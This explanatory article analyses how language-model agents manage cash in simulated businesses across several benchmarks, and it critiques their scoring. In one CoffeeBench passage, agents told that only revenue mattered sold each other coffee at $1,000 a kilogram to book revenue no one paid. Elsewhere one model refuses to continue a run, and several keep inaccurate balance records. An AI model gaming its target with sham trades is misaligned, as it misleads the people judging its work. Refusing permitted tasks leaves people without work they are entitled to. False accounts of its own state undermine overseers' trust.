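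Credit can shorten or lengthen the wait for money. A roaster that buys beans on 30-day terms and sells the coffee for cash within two weeks gets its money before it has to pay for the beans. One that pays for beans at once and gives a retailer 30 days to pay has to cover its costs for more than a month, and could be unable to pay its bills even while reporting a profit.

Even so, a roaster that did nothing lost only $2,806 in the 90 days, partly because stock went stale. At that rate, the opening cash of $7,000 would last more than seven months, so an agent risks running out only if it buys or lends too much.

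| Model running the roaster | Average net income |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 |
| Simple rule | $3,163 |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 bought green beans for about $4 a kilogram, while other models paid $5 to $7, and both leaders sold roasted coffee at the highest prices. The same Sonnet model ran the other five firms, so in these runs it was bargaining with copies of itself, which may have helped. Claude Opus 5.5 kept careful cash records, tracking what it owed and was owed, with due dates and cash forecasts, but still made only about a third as much as Sonnet.

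Older models could fail here without making any obvious error. In an earlier version of *CoffeeBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept reasoning coherently about its business but repeatedly took no action, and earned little. Its successor, Claude Haiku 5.5, made $5,040 in the current version, more than the simple rule did.

The agents' trading also depended on how their instructions defined success. None of the tested models traded with the rival roaster when told to maximise net income. Sugiura and colleagues then told both roasters that only revenue mattered and that they would lose their jobs if they missed a $20,000 target. When GPT-6 Astra ran both, each agent sold the other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram and recorded $30,000 of revenue. Neither received any cash during the 30-day simulation, as the terms allowed 90 days to pay.

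## Simulated startups, where spending pays back late

A shop can earn back the price of a crate of drinks within two weeks, but a young software company may spend for months on a product or on winning a client's trust before it sees any return, with bills to pay in the meantime. Two tests from 2026 put agents in charge of such a company. In YC-Bench, the $200,000 start-up described at the beginning, an agent that does nothing goes bankrupt at the fifth payroll. In CEO-Bench, an idle company pays only for its servers, and agents go bankrupt by spending. The published results only cover models up to April 2026 for YC-Bench and July 2026 for CEO-Bench, so they predate the GPT-6 models that lead the vending benchmark.

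### A company that starts at break-even

The agent in YC-Bench earns money by completing contracts for six clients in four fields, such as model training and data engineering. If each setting is at the midpoint of the range that He and colleagues publish, the eight employees complete about 320 units of work a day, and an average contract needs 900 units and pays about $6,300. They can therefore finish seven or eight contracts a month and bring in about $49,000, barely more than the opening payroll of about $47,000.

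Each finished contract raises the pay of everyone who worked on it by about 1%, so the payroll keeps growing. After six months at this pace, the payroll would be about $70,000 and the income still $49,000. Employees get faster with practice, and a better reputation unlocks better-paid contracts, but the company has to improve quickly just to keep paying its staff. An agent can slow the raises by assigning fewer people to each contract, at the risk of missing the deadline.

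The largest improvement comes from building trust with a client. After about five contracts for the same client, later ones need noticeably less work, and at full trust they need half as much. In the example above, this would double the company's income to about $98,000 a month. About 30% of contracts are open only to companies the client already trusts. Working for one client slightly reduces trust with the others, so an agent that spreads its work evenly may never build much trust with any of them. Building trust mostly takes time. Five contracts occupy the full staff for about three weeks, during which the agent has to pass up better-paid work from other clients.

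About a third of the clients offer contracts that are designed to fail. Once the agent accepts one, the work at least triples. An average contract should take the full staff about three working days and is due in about a week, but after tripling it takes more than eight working days. The fine for missing the deadline is about $2,200, far less than the roughly $11,000 in wages for a wasted week. These clients also pay well, so an agent can't avoid them by looking at the price.

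The agent can identify these clients fairly easily in other ways. It can see the amount of work before and after it accepts, and a single command shows how often the company has succeeded with each client. An agent that notices the increase can cancel at once, losing some reputation but not the week.

He and colleagues list the following averages on their leaderboard:

| Model | Average final cash | Bankruptcies in three runs |
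|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1,270,000 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | $1,210,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | $1,000,000 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $409,000 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $203,000 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $138,000 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $104,000 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 | $91,000 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $66,000 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $39,000 | 1 |
| Grok 4.20 | $25,000 | 2 |
| Greedy rule | $0 | 3 |

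Their paper ranks the models in the same order but shows slightly worse results. It puts seven models, including Flash Lite, below the opening $200,000 and reports 14 bankruptcies in the 36 runs, compared with ten on the leaderboard.

The averages don't show some large differences between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt in two of its three simulated worlds. Bankrupt runs appear to count as zero, so it must have ended the third with about $310,000, a good profit.

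The three leaders pulled away from the rest within about 60 days. They concentrated on one or two clients early and accepted bad contracts at a quarter of the rate of the next best model. Half of the models accepted bad contracts more often than they would have by choosing at random, which suggests that the high pay attracted them. He and colleagues attribute 47% of bankruptcies to the clients offering these contracts. That figure is hard to interpret because it comes from a breakdown of missed deadlines, and a company usually misses several for different reasons before it fails.

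The greedy rule is a poor baseline because it went bankrupt in all three runs, so no model could do worse. It picks the highest-paying work, which leads it towards clients who inflate the work, and it assigns everybody every time, which maximises the raises.

Gemini 3 Flash makes a better comparison because it behaved almost like a fixed rule. Turn after turn, it accepted a contract, assigned all eight employees, started the work and advanced the clock. It rarely inspected anything, and it failed all twelve of the bad contracts it accepted. It still never went bankrupt and nearly doubled its money, and seven of the twelve models did worse. A simple routine can apparently survive the simulated year as long as it doesn't always choose the highest-paying contract.

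### Agents that saw the danger and carried on

Since YC-Bench shows the agent its runway every turn, the bankrupt companies must have failed at a later step than seeing the balance.

Grok 4.20 kept accurate notes, writing that its runway was down to one month and naming a client to avoid. Later, with six days left, it accepted a contract from a different client for whom it had never successfully completed a contract. It had also accepted a contract in March that it neither finished nor cancelled in the 81 days before the company went bankrupt.

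By then, a better choice probably would not have saved the company. In six days the staff could finish one average contract, perhaps two, and earn $6,000 to $13,000 towards a payroll of at least $47,000. The agent can't lay anyone off or raise money, so it can only recover by earning more each week, which requires trust that takes about three weeks to build. Even the warning at one month came late. Grok needed to change course as soon as its wages exceeded its income, while it could still cover three or four payrolls.

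He and colleagues suggest that Grok deliberated too much and acted too little, because it issued only 0.92 commands a turn, which they call the lowest rate of any model. Their table lists three lower rates, including 0.24 for Gemini 3 Flash, which they also describe as issuing four commands every turn. The measure looks unreliable, and it doesn't explain why one model survived and the other failed.

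In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a different mistake by ignoring its own rules. On the seventh turn, it wrote down a correct test for accepting a contract (the work divided by the staff's speed must be less than the time allowed) and resolved to do one contract at a time. On the eighth turn, it accepted four without inspecting any of them. Over the whole run, it averaged more than seven contracts at once and reached sixteen. Employees split their time among their contracts, so seven average contracts in parallel would each take about 20 working days, while deadlines were about a week.

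Sonnet failed 17 contracts, 41% of which would have succeeded if it had assigned all eight employees. When the company was $3,000 overdrawn, Sonnet's notes still listed a balance of $152,000, even though the summary at the top of every turn showed the correct figure. It wrote to its scratchpad more often per turn than GLM-5, which earned over eleven times as much, so a lack of note-taking doesn't explain Sonnet's failure.

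He and colleagues call this a gap between reasoning and execution, but the test's instructions probably contributed to it. They tell the agent to run several contracts at once when possible, and to start a second one before advancing the clock. These instructions stay in view all year and contradict Sonnet's sensible rule. They also warn that a missed deadline means no reward and a loss of reputation, but don't mention the fine. Claude Opus 4.6 worked under the same instructions and still settled on one contract at a time, so a capable agent could disregard the advice to run several. Even so, the instructions make Sonnet's runs weaker evidence that models can't follow their own plans.

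Opus broke its own rules too, though less often. In its worst run, it accepted a contract in August from a client it had already blacklisted, and it missed nine ordinary deadlines in the second half of the year as it took on harder work. That run still ended with $750,000. An agent with a large balance can absorb mistakes that would bankrupt one with barely enough cash to make payroll.

### Five hundred days on a million dollars

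In CEO-Bench, the agent runs a subscription software company called NovaMind for 500 days. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and the run ends if its cash falls below zero. The simulator contains 26 groups of potential customers. Each customer has a budget and a minimum quality they will accept at a given price. They subscribe if the product meets that minimum, pay every 30 days, and cancel when it no longer does.

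The agent can't see these minimums or how satisfied anyone is, so it has to infer both from sign-ups, cancellations, support requests and complaints on a simulated social network. It also sets prices, buys advertising and server capacity, negotiates with business customers, and pays for product development.

Development is the slowest of these to pay back. Each day's work adds a little quality, and larger research projects take an uncertain number of days or weeks and give an uncertain result. For work aimed at a single customer group, the formula that Chen and colleagues use makes the gain proportional to a logarithm:

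quality gained in a day ∝ ln(1 + daily spending ÷ $5,000)

Each extra dollar spent on the same day adds less quality than the one before. Spending $6,000 a day for ten days adds about three times as much quality as spending $60,000 on one day. An agent that protects its cash for months and then tries to catch up therefore gets much less for its money. During those months, competitors also keep raising the quality that customers expect.

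Claude Fable 5's best run shows how bad a sound investment can look at first. Its cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 in the first 30 days, or about $12,500 a day, which left 50 days of runway at that rate. The run finished with $12.6 million. In Vending-Bench 2, by contrast, the same model's balance rose fairly steadily after some early ups and downs.

These are results from the revised version of the test, published in July 2026:

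| | Bankruptcies in three runs | Final cash in the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | under $1 million |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | under $1 million |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | under $1 million |
| Simple rule (one run) | 0 | $15.8 million |

The first results, from June, were much higher. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported best runs of $47.15 million for Fable 5 and $27.8 million for Opus 4.8. The simple rule finished with $15.8 million, the same as in July. According to The Decoder, Fable 5 refused to continue one of its runs and Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests in the other two, so Fable 5's June result was not entirely its own.

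Opus 4.8's best result fell by more than 90% between two versions of one test. The simulator's treatment of usage allowances seems to have changed between the versions, which may explain part of the fall. A small allowance saves the company computing costs, but it also makes the product less attractive to customers. The original formula subtracted a separate penalty for a small allowance, while the newer one scales down the perceived quality of the whole product. The scores depend heavily on such details of the simulated market, so they are a poor guide to what these models would earn in a real one.

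### What an idle company would have kept

Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 survived all nine of their runs in the July version, but this doesn't show that they managed money well, because a company that did nothing could also survive. Almost every cost in the simulator comes from the agent's purchases or its customers. The exception is a fixed charge for server capacity, so a company with no customers, advertising or development would pay only for the smallest capacity on offer. If that capacity cost $100 a day, the company would finish with $950,000. At $1,000 a day, it would finish with $500,000.

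Chen and colleagues don't report a run in which the agent does nothing, so the exact comparison depends on that charge. Unless the charge is high, these three agents could have done about as well or better by leaving the company alone. They survived by losing money slowly, which doesn't show that they managed it well.

In the June results, Claude Opus 4.7 never went bankrupt, but even its best run lost 61% of its cash, ending with about $390,000. It tended to respond to each setback by cutting spending again to protect its cash. Such cuts can shrink a company because a product that stops improving falls behind what customers expect. Some customers leave and income drops, which gives the agent another reason to cut.

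Opus 4.7 was among the quickest models to mention competitors in its files after one of them first improved its product. It seems to have noticed the threat but chosen a response that made the company less able to meet it.

In its best July run, Fable 5 instead kept trying new combinations of prices, product spending, server capacity and advertising, and its balance fell and recovered several times before it grew. These trials cost money, but the agent learned from them what customers would pay for, which it would not have been told. One of its other two runs ended in bankruptcy, which the same readiness to spend may also have caused, so we can't tell from the best run whether the habit is safe.

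The averages suggest that the risk was still worth taking for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt twice and finished once with $11.3 million, an average of about $3.8 million. Fable 5 averaged between $4.2 million and $8.4 million, depending on the result of its second surviving run. Opus 4.8 averaged between $0.8 million and $1.6 million, which may be no better than an idle company. An agent told to maximise final cash could reasonably accept GPT-5.6 Sol's odds (see the section on theory), but someone who had invested their own $1 million might prefer an idle company. Three runs are too few to estimate the odds reliably.

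### Forecasts, and where the money went

Chen and colleagues compared the weekly cash forecasts that agents made in the first four weeks with the actual balances four weeks later. In the June tests, Opus 4.8 had the smallest average error, and the models that later did well generally forecast better than the rest. This makes sense because an agent that can't predict its balance can't tell whether an investment will pay back before the money runs out.

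Chen and colleagues express the errors as percentages, so the comparison partly reflects how much cash each model has left. A $100,000 mistake is 10% of a $1 million balance but half of a $200,000 one, so a model that burns its cash quickly will tend to look like a bad forecaster even if its errors in dollars are no larger than the others'. Forecasting is also easiest in the early weeks, when most companies still have plenty of money. These figures don't show whether agents predict their cash well when it is nearly gone, when a wrong forecast does the most damage.

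Some agents made far more elaborate forecasts than the test required. On day 77 of its best June run, Opus 4.8 had about $1.27 million and wrote a program to project its cash for 26 weeks under several scenarios. The worst left the company about $8 million overdrawn, and the best left it with about $30 million. The plan it was testing started with spending of at least $143,500 a day. At that rate, if all income had stopped, the cash would have lasted less than nine days, compared with 27 days for the median small business in the JPMorgan Chase Institute's study. The agent was taking a very large risk, but it had at least projected what would happen if things went badly. The run finished with $27.8 million.

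Agents were worse at putting money where it earned most. CEO-Bench has five advertising channels, and the best one differs between customer groups. Spreading advertising at random would put 20% of it into the best channel for each group, and most models in the June tests put in less. This suggests that they were acting on a wrong idea of where their customers were and hadn't checked it against the sign-ups in their own database. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did better. GPT-5.5 also searched its negotiation records, which costs the company nothing, and found, for example, that it had lost 403 of 413 deals with one group of business customers at about $40 a seat.

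Development spending differed even more between models. The agent can improve the product for all customers or for one group, and competitors copy general improvements more easily. When they catch up, they raise customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of the general improvement the company has built up. If general improvements have raised quality by ten points, the competitors' next response can cancel two to five of those points. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 spent almost 90% of their development money on particular groups. Kimi K2.6 spent 10% that way, so most of its development money went to improvements that rivals could quickly match.

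Chen and colleagues tested how much these competitors matter by weakening the competitors' response, then removing it and leaving only a preset series of improvements, and finally removing competitors altogether. The task became substantially easier with weaker competitors, and much easier again with none. Many of the failures in CEO-Bench therefore probably began when the product fell behind, and the cash shortage followed. Because competitors keep improving, the agent has to keep paying for quality even after its income covers its costs, or it loses the customers who provide that income. If they didn't improve, it could build a good product and then live on the income from it.

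Chen and colleagues also measured adaptation by how soon the word "competitor" appeared in an agent's files, and planning by how often the agent wrote "if". The stronger models did well on both, but these are crude measures. Opus 4.7, for example, wrote about competitors early but still had no useful answer to them.

### The same company with fifty days

Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents to maximise their cash over that period. In the June tests, only GPT-5.5 made a profit. The researchers conclude that most models coordinate decisions poorly even when the goal is short-term.

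A shorter run makes planning somewhat easier, but it also removes most of the time in which spending can pay back. Fable 5's cash was down 37% on day 30 of its best full-length run, and an agent on the same course would have needed a remarkable recovery to break even by day 50. A customer who joins in the fourth week will pay at most once before the run ends. With only 50 days, few of the company's options can pass the earlier test for investing before a known end date.

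So a sensible agent would have spent very little, and an idle one would have kept nearly all its money unless server capacity is expensive. GPT-5.5's profit shows that some quick returns were available. The agents that lost money were told how short the period was but apparently didn't cut their spending enough. Their losses are better evidence of poor judgement than a loss in the full-length version, where spending that causes an early loss may bring a profit later.

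### A simple rule that earned more than the agents

The $15.8 million company in the July table used no language model. It fixed its prices on the first day and sold to a single group of customers. It spent $6,000 a day developing the product for that group and $200 a day on general development. From day 20 it also spent $750 a day on advertising. It paid for customer support in proportion to the number of subscribers and adjusted its server capacity to recent use. If its cash fell to a set floor, it would stop all development and advertising until the balance recovered.

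Chen and colleagues tried this rule with floors of $100,000 and $300,000 and got identical results, so the balance must never have fallen to $300,000. With no income, the rule's spending would have reduced $1 million to $300,000 by about day 100, so customers must have been covering a good part of the costs before then.

In this simulation, a rule that followed a steady plan earned more than Fable 5's best run without coming near bankruptcy. This suggests that the bankrupt agents were reckless by the standard set out earlier, since they took more risk without earning more. But they could not have known the plan in advance, and the rule had several advantages over them.

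The rule benefited from practice, because Chen and colleagues picked the best of 24 versions after testing each over the full 500 days. It also placed its advertisements using the simulator's own table of which channel works best for each group, while the agents had to infer this information. The people who chose the 24 versions had written the simulator, so they presumably had a good idea of which prices and spending levels were worth trying.

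The shared seed makes this worse, because Chen and colleagues selected the winning version on seed 42 and also ran every model on it. Part of the rule's success may come from happening to suit when competitors improved and demand changed in that world. A fairer comparison would choose the version on some seeds, score it on others, and report results for the typical version as well as the best one. Testing the models on several seeds would also show how they vary between worlds, since three runs on one seed show only how inconsistently a model behaves in a single world.

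But the rule did no market research, offered no discounts, never read the social network and didn't change its plan when conditions changed. It also ignored business customers, who make up about 70% of the revenue in Chen and colleagues' estimate of what the market could yield. An agent could have done much the same by working out the best channel from its records and spending steadily on one group, and it would still have had the rest of the market to pursue. The rule is a poor measure of what an average strategy earns, but it shows that consistent spending could succeed in this world without brilliant decisions.

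Chen and colleagues also estimate that a company could end with as much as $2.2 billion, and they treat the gap between this and the agents' results as a sign of how much room for improvement remains. They present the figure as a rough calculation, not a workable plan. They add up the revenue from all 26 customer groups, subtract the costs and roughly halve the result to allow for friction. But they assume that the company starts $9.2 million of research on the first day and runs servers that cost about $75,000 a day, which would bankrupt a company with $1 million before the second day. The true limit is probably much lower, because the estimate leaves out the time a company would need to earn enough to afford this spending.

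Outside funding could shorten that climb, but neither test offers any. YC-Bench has no command for raising funds, and Chen and colleagues left fundraising out of CEO-Bench to keep each run affordable. With 50 days of runway on day 30, Fable 5 could only cut costs or wait for customers to pay, whereas a founder would normally have been talking to investors already.

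## A simulated finance chief who must raise money before it is needed

Han and colleagues built EnterpriseArena, a simulation in which an agent acts as chief financial officer of a consumer lender. The agent can ask investors and banks for money, and the models that never asked went bankrupt in every run. The company starts with $15 million in cash, no debt, and 5,000 borrowers with loans averaging $10,000. The simulation lasts 132 months, or eleven years, and ends early if cash falls below zero.

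A lender can run out of cash even if its borrowers pay reliably, because it hands over the full amount of each loan up front and gets the money back over years. In the year before the simulation starts, this company lent out $65.9 million, received $13.8 million in repayments, and earned only $170,000 in cash from its operations.

Han and colleagues published the first version of their paper in March 2026. A later revision covers 23 models and four harnesses, and 15.4% of its runs survive all 132 months. The results for individual models below come from the first version, which tested eleven.

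### One action a month

Each month, the agent can use its 20 queries to check the bank balance, open the accounts, project future cash or look up market data. It must then take exactly one action: ask for funds, close the books (which brings the company's records up to date) or pass. It therefore can't ask for funds and close the books in the same month. It starts each month without the previous month's conversation, but the harness shows the agent its five latest notes, and it can search for older ones.

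Each query takes $5,000 off the agent's final score rather than its bank balance, so checking can't bankrupt the company. An agent that made all 20 queries every month would lose $13.2 million, almost as much as the opening cash, but one balance check a month would cost only $660,000 over the whole run. Time limits the agent more than access to information does, because it has only 132 actions and money can take half a year to arrive after a request.

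### What a request brings

The agent can sell shares or borrow. The simulator decides at random whether a request succeeds. For shares,

chance of success = market chance × 0.75ⁿ

where n is the number of share sales the company has already completed. The market chance falls when investors expect volatile share prices. After three sales, the chance is 42% of what it would be for a company that had sold none. The size of the earlier sales makes no difference, so a sensible agent asks rarely and asks for a lot.

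The market chance for loans depends on interest rates, and the company's existing debt can reduce it. Debt of up to half of shareholders' equity has no effect. When debt reaches 80% of equity, the chance falls to 55% of its normal level, and at about 117% nobody will lend.

A successful request brings in between 70% and 100% of the amount requested, so an agent that needs at least $10 million should ask for about $14.3 million. The agent waits one to six months to learn the outcome, with each delay equally likely. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran the simulation to test a way of guiding agents, and found in *Procedural Graphs* that the simulator rejects a second request while the first is pending, so the agent can't shorten the wait by asking twice.

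Suppose the company has $8 million and burns $2 million a month, so it has four months of runway, and a request has a 60% chance of success. If the agent asks now, only four of the six possible delays are short enough for the money to arrive before the company goes bankrupt, so the chance that this request saves the company is 0.6 × 4/6, or 40%. The agent can try again if a refusal comes early, which raises the total to 44%. An agent that starts asking with eight months of runway has an 80% chance of getting money in time, and one that starts with twelve months has a 93% chance. The trigger for asking, described in the section on theory, therefore covers the whole lead time plus a buffer.

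Lu and colleagues describe a run by Grok 4.1 Fast. By month 31 its cash had fallen by $7.4 million in one month to $14.2 million, enough to last less than two months at that rate. The agent wrote that it had "infinite runway" and closed the books. A month later, with $6.2 million left, it requested $20 million from a share sale. In month 33 it had $683,000 and tried to borrow $10 million, but the simulator rejected the loan request because its share sale request was still pending.

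### Eleven models and two professionals

One of the two human players had more than eight years of experience in company finance, and the other had more than fourteen. They used the same tools and actions as the agents. Each figure in the table is an average over runs, with bankrupt runs scored as zero.

| | Runs survived | Score | Months lasted | Money raised | Peak cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
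| Finance professionals | 100% | $152.2m | 131 | $207.1m | $181.2m |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | $78.8m | 117 | $92.4m | $100.2m |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | $26.1m | 96 | $61.9m | $54.2m |
| GLM-5 | 20% | $29.2m | 69 | $73.0m | $77.5m |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | $20.0m | 63 | $31.3m | $56.2m |
| Llama 3 8B | 20% | $16.1m | 68 | $26.7m | $52.1m |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | $16.0m | 69 | $25.9m | $52.4m |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0% | $0 | 50 | $11.4m | $45.2m |
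| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | $0 | 50 | $9.1m | $43.5m |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0% | $0 | 43 | $5.5m | $41.2m |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | $0 | 43 | $1.7m | $38.9m |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | $0 | 38 | $0 | $38.8m |

The six models that survived at least once raised about $26 million or more on average, while the five that never survived raised less than $12 million. This comparison is partly circular, because a company that lasts longer has more time to raise money. Still, other habits, such as closing the books each month, explain survival less well. The professionals closed their books in 94% of months, which kept them informed with very few queries, and Qwen3.5-9B did so more often than any other model. But Mistral Small never survived, even though it closed its books in 20% of months, more often than eight of the other models.

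The professionals also asked for much larger amounts. Each made four or five requests on average over eleven years and succeeded about three times, raising about $69 million each time. Qwen3.5-9B made about 16 requests per run and succeeded about four times, raising about $24 million each time. Each share sale makes the next one harder whatever its size, so small requests waste the company's best chances to raise money. The revised version lists request sizing, observation and timing among the agents' main failures.

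The two people followed different plans. The spread of their results implies that one raised about $110 million, all from shares, and the other raised about $304 million, half of it borrowed. Their cash never fell much below the opening $15 million, and its lowest point averaged $14.3 million.

### An agent that stopped looking

GPT-5.4 began well. It made nine queries before its first decision, found that new loans had used up $52.1 million in the previous year, and concluded that survival depended on slowing growth or raising capital soon. But it then ran a twelve-month forecast on the default settings, which showed cash rising from $15 million to $30.6 million, and decided it didn't need to raise capital yet.

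The forecast was right for a while. In this run, cash peaked at $40.3 million in month 24, although the agent had done nothing but pass. By month 27 it had fallen to $34.4 million, enough to last more than 17 months at the average loss of the previous three months. But by month 34 only $1.9 million was left, so an agent that relied on this simple runway formula would have expected ten more months than it had. GPT-5.4 didn't calculate a runway in month 27. It made no queries, quoted the previous month's balance and passed.

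The company recovered to about $15 million by month 52, which gave the agent a second chance. At month 54 the agent wrote that cash was strong and that it had no need to spend queries that month. A balance check would have taken $5,000 off its score. At month 58 it wrote that cash was healthy at $6.3 million, but the company had about $550,000 and was bankrupt a month later. An accurate figure at month 58 would probably have come too late. The agent needed to ask for money several months earlier, preferably in the first two years.

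GPT-5.4 passed in 99% of months across its five runs, and apparently asked for money only once in all of them. That request succeeded.

### An agent that kept forecasting

Qwen3.5-397B failed in almost the opposite way. In the run that Han and colleagues describe, it made 45 cash forecasts in 34 months but checked its bank balance only nine times and never opened the company's financial records. In month 18 it adopted a plan to grow the loan portfolio by 3% a month. The portfolio was shrinking, and fell from $29.3 million to $27.5 million over the next few months, but the model assumed 3% growth in each new forecast, which made the plan look sound.

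None of the three monthly actions sets a growth rate, so the plan seems to have existed only in the forecasts. The agent typed an assumption into a tool and treated the output as evidence for that assumption. As cash fell, it ran more forecasts, including four in month 31. It finally asked for money in month 33, with $261,000 left, and went bankrupt before any arrived.

This was a bad run even for Qwen3.5-397B, which made three or four requests per run on average and survived one run in five. But Lu and colleagues found the same constant checking and inaction in Gemini 3.5 Flash, which made almost 19 queries a month, nearly the full allowance. It raised nothing in 50 runs, all of which ended in bankruptcy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about one query every eight months, raised $152 million on average and survived 44% of its runs.

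Agents can therefore fail with too little information or with plenty of it. GPT-5.4 failed to see its balance, while Qwen3.5-397B saw that its cash was falling but didn't act until the last month.

### When the money ran out

According to Han and colleagues, most failures came between months 40 and 60, when conditions turned from favourable to adverse. The professionals had already built a reserve of more than $150 million in the first 20 months. Qwen3.5-9B was the only model to build a comparable one.

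The average lifespans suggest that failures clustered around two dates. GPT-5.4's runs lasted 43 months on average, with a standard deviation of 14. Three runs ending around month 33 and two around month 59 would produce both figures. Failures around the same two months would also closely reproduce the results for Llama 3.3 70B and, with one surviving run added, for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two failures described above also match these dates.

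Lu and colleagues describe a simulator with crises at months 32, 59 and 112. The agent doesn't know about these crises in advance, and during each one borrowers repay less of what they owe. The researchers ran four models without guidance, 50 times each. Every run reached month 32, but 121 of the 200 ended before month 59.

An agent could hardly have predicted the first two crises from market data. The simulator uses real data from January 2015 to December 2025 with the dates disguised, so the crises in months 32 and 59 fall in about September 2017 and December 2019. The American economy was growing at both times, though the pandemic recession started shortly after the second. In month 30, the index of expected stock-market volatility was 10.5, little more than half its long-run average.

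So the test mainly rewards holding a large enough buffer against trouble that comes without warning, although Han and colleagues present the failures as an inability to anticipate change. The months before the first crisis were a good time to sell shares because the market was calm. But the company had plenty of cash then, so an agent that waited for a visible need would miss the opportunity.

### Raised money counts as success

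The scoring overstates the benefit of raising money early. The score is cash plus five times the last year's revenue, with nothing subtracted for debt or for the share of the company that the original owners have given up. An agent that raises $50 million and leaves it in the bank therefore adds $50 million to its score.

Cash made up about 90% of the professionals' $152.2 million score. They raised $207.1 million on average and ended with $136.7 million in cash, and the rest of the score implies that the company was earning only about $3 million a year in revenue. The professionals were far better than the models at keeping the company alive, but the score is little help in judging whether investors would have been pleased.

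GPT-5.4's stated reason for inaction was often to avoid diluting the owners. A real finance chief would share that concern, at least while the company was safe. But the agent had been told that its score counted cash and not dilution, so its reasoning was wrong by that measure. It was also wrong for the owners, since they lost everything in a bankruptcy.

### How much the comparison can show

The most surprising result is that Qwen3.5-9B survived four runs out of five, while a version of Qwen3.5 with more than 40 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) survived one. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about a fifth of the time. The smaller model's lead over the models as a group is more convincing. If all eleven had the same chance of surviving a run, about 17%, the chance that any of them would survive four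 or more out of five would be only about 4%.

The small model's success may be due more to a habit of requesting money early than to foresight. It made its first request by month 3, reasoning that the loan portfolio was shrinking and the company needed to grow, but it had rated the risk of running out of cash as low, just as GPT-5.4 had. Every run uses the same economic history, with random variation only in the company's own results and its fundraising, so a model that tends to request money early will do well each time, whatever its reasons. Moving the crises to different months would show whether it adapts. A fixed rule that requested a large sum whenever no request was pending would be a useful baseline for measuring how much of the task requires judgement.

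The human comparison comes from two people who each did one run. Even if professionals like them survived only 22% of the time, there would be about a one in twenty chance that both survived. Their large reserves are better evidence of skill than their survival rate, because the reserves show that both people stayed far from bankruptcy throughout.

Some of the first version's claims also conflict with its table. It gives the overall survival rate as 16%, but the table's eleven rates average 19%. Gemini 3.1 Pro probably explains the difference. Its listed survival rate is 50%, which is impossible with five runs, and its listed averages and spreads fit two runs, one of which survived. The other ten models survived eight of 50 runs, which is exactly 16%. The revision's 15.4% doesn't explain the mismatch, but it is the better figure to quote because it comes from a larger set of models and harnesses.

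The lowest average peak cash in the table is $38.8 million, for a model that raised nothing. The company more than doubled its opening $15 million in its first two years without raising money, which probably helped convince the agents that they were safe. The first version also says that most models stayed near $15 million and so had little margin when conditions worsened, which doesn't fit these figures. The revision's abstract doesn't repeat the claim.

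Lu and colleagues' reruns give steadier estimates because they include 50 runs per model. Grok 4.1 Fast survived 26% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6%, compared with 50% in the first version. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the first version's figure comes from only two runs, and a model with a 6% survival rate would survive at least one of two runs about 12% of the time. The simulators may also differ. Lu and colleagues report that repayment rates drop to 60% in the second crisis and 40% in the third, but the first version's rules never let the company collect less than 85% of what it is owed.

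## Experiments that change the agent's memory, tools or training

Gemini 3.5 Flash went bankrupt in all 50 of its unaided runs as the simulated lender's finance chief and never raised any money. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues gave the same model a short written procedure, and it survived 17 of 20 runs. They didn't change the model, so at least some failures in these simulations depend on other parts of the agent. Experiments that keep the task fixed and change one part of the agent help to show how many failures do.

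### Larger windows and better notes

When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini a larger context window in the original vending simulation, its results got worse, even though agents forget orders and debts that drop out of the window. They tested only one weak model, with five runs per setting, so this is poor evidence that extra memory does harm. It does suggest that a short memory wasn't the main cause of that model's poor results.

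Backlund and Petersson's agents could also store notes in a scratchpad, a table of named entries and a searchable archive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in that test, wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day, covering sales, stock and whether the day had gone well, but it never read the summaries back. The researchers suggest that writing them may still have helped it reason. So we can't tell whether an agent uses notes as memory or to reason just by counting how often it writes them.

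How a harness manages old text seems to matter mainly when the text doesn't fit in the context window. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared five levels of context management on programming tasks. With a 128,000-token window, the level made little difference. One model's median attempt took 39 to 42 turns at every level. Differences appeared only with a 32,000-token window, which was too small for the work.

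A simulated business produces far more text than a 40-turn programming task, so its harness has more chances to lose something important. In early trials of CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues found that two open-source harnesses, OpenCode and Pi, didn't manage context reliably enough for 500 simulated days, so they wrote the harness described earlier, which clears the history every week.

In YC-Bench, the scratchpad is the only thing the agent retains after 20 turns, and He and colleagues call its use the strongest predictor of success. This correlation has at least two explanations other than the notes causing the success. A more capable model may both write better notes and choose better contracts. A company that survives also has more time to write notes than one that goes bankrupt.

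Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed despite writing plenty of notes, so the content of notes may matter more than their number. He et al. classified the notes from 30 runs and found that they included a list of clients to work for in only six runs, and named no client to avoid in about two-thirds. But a good list helps only if the agent acts on it, and Sonnet ignored other rules it had written down.

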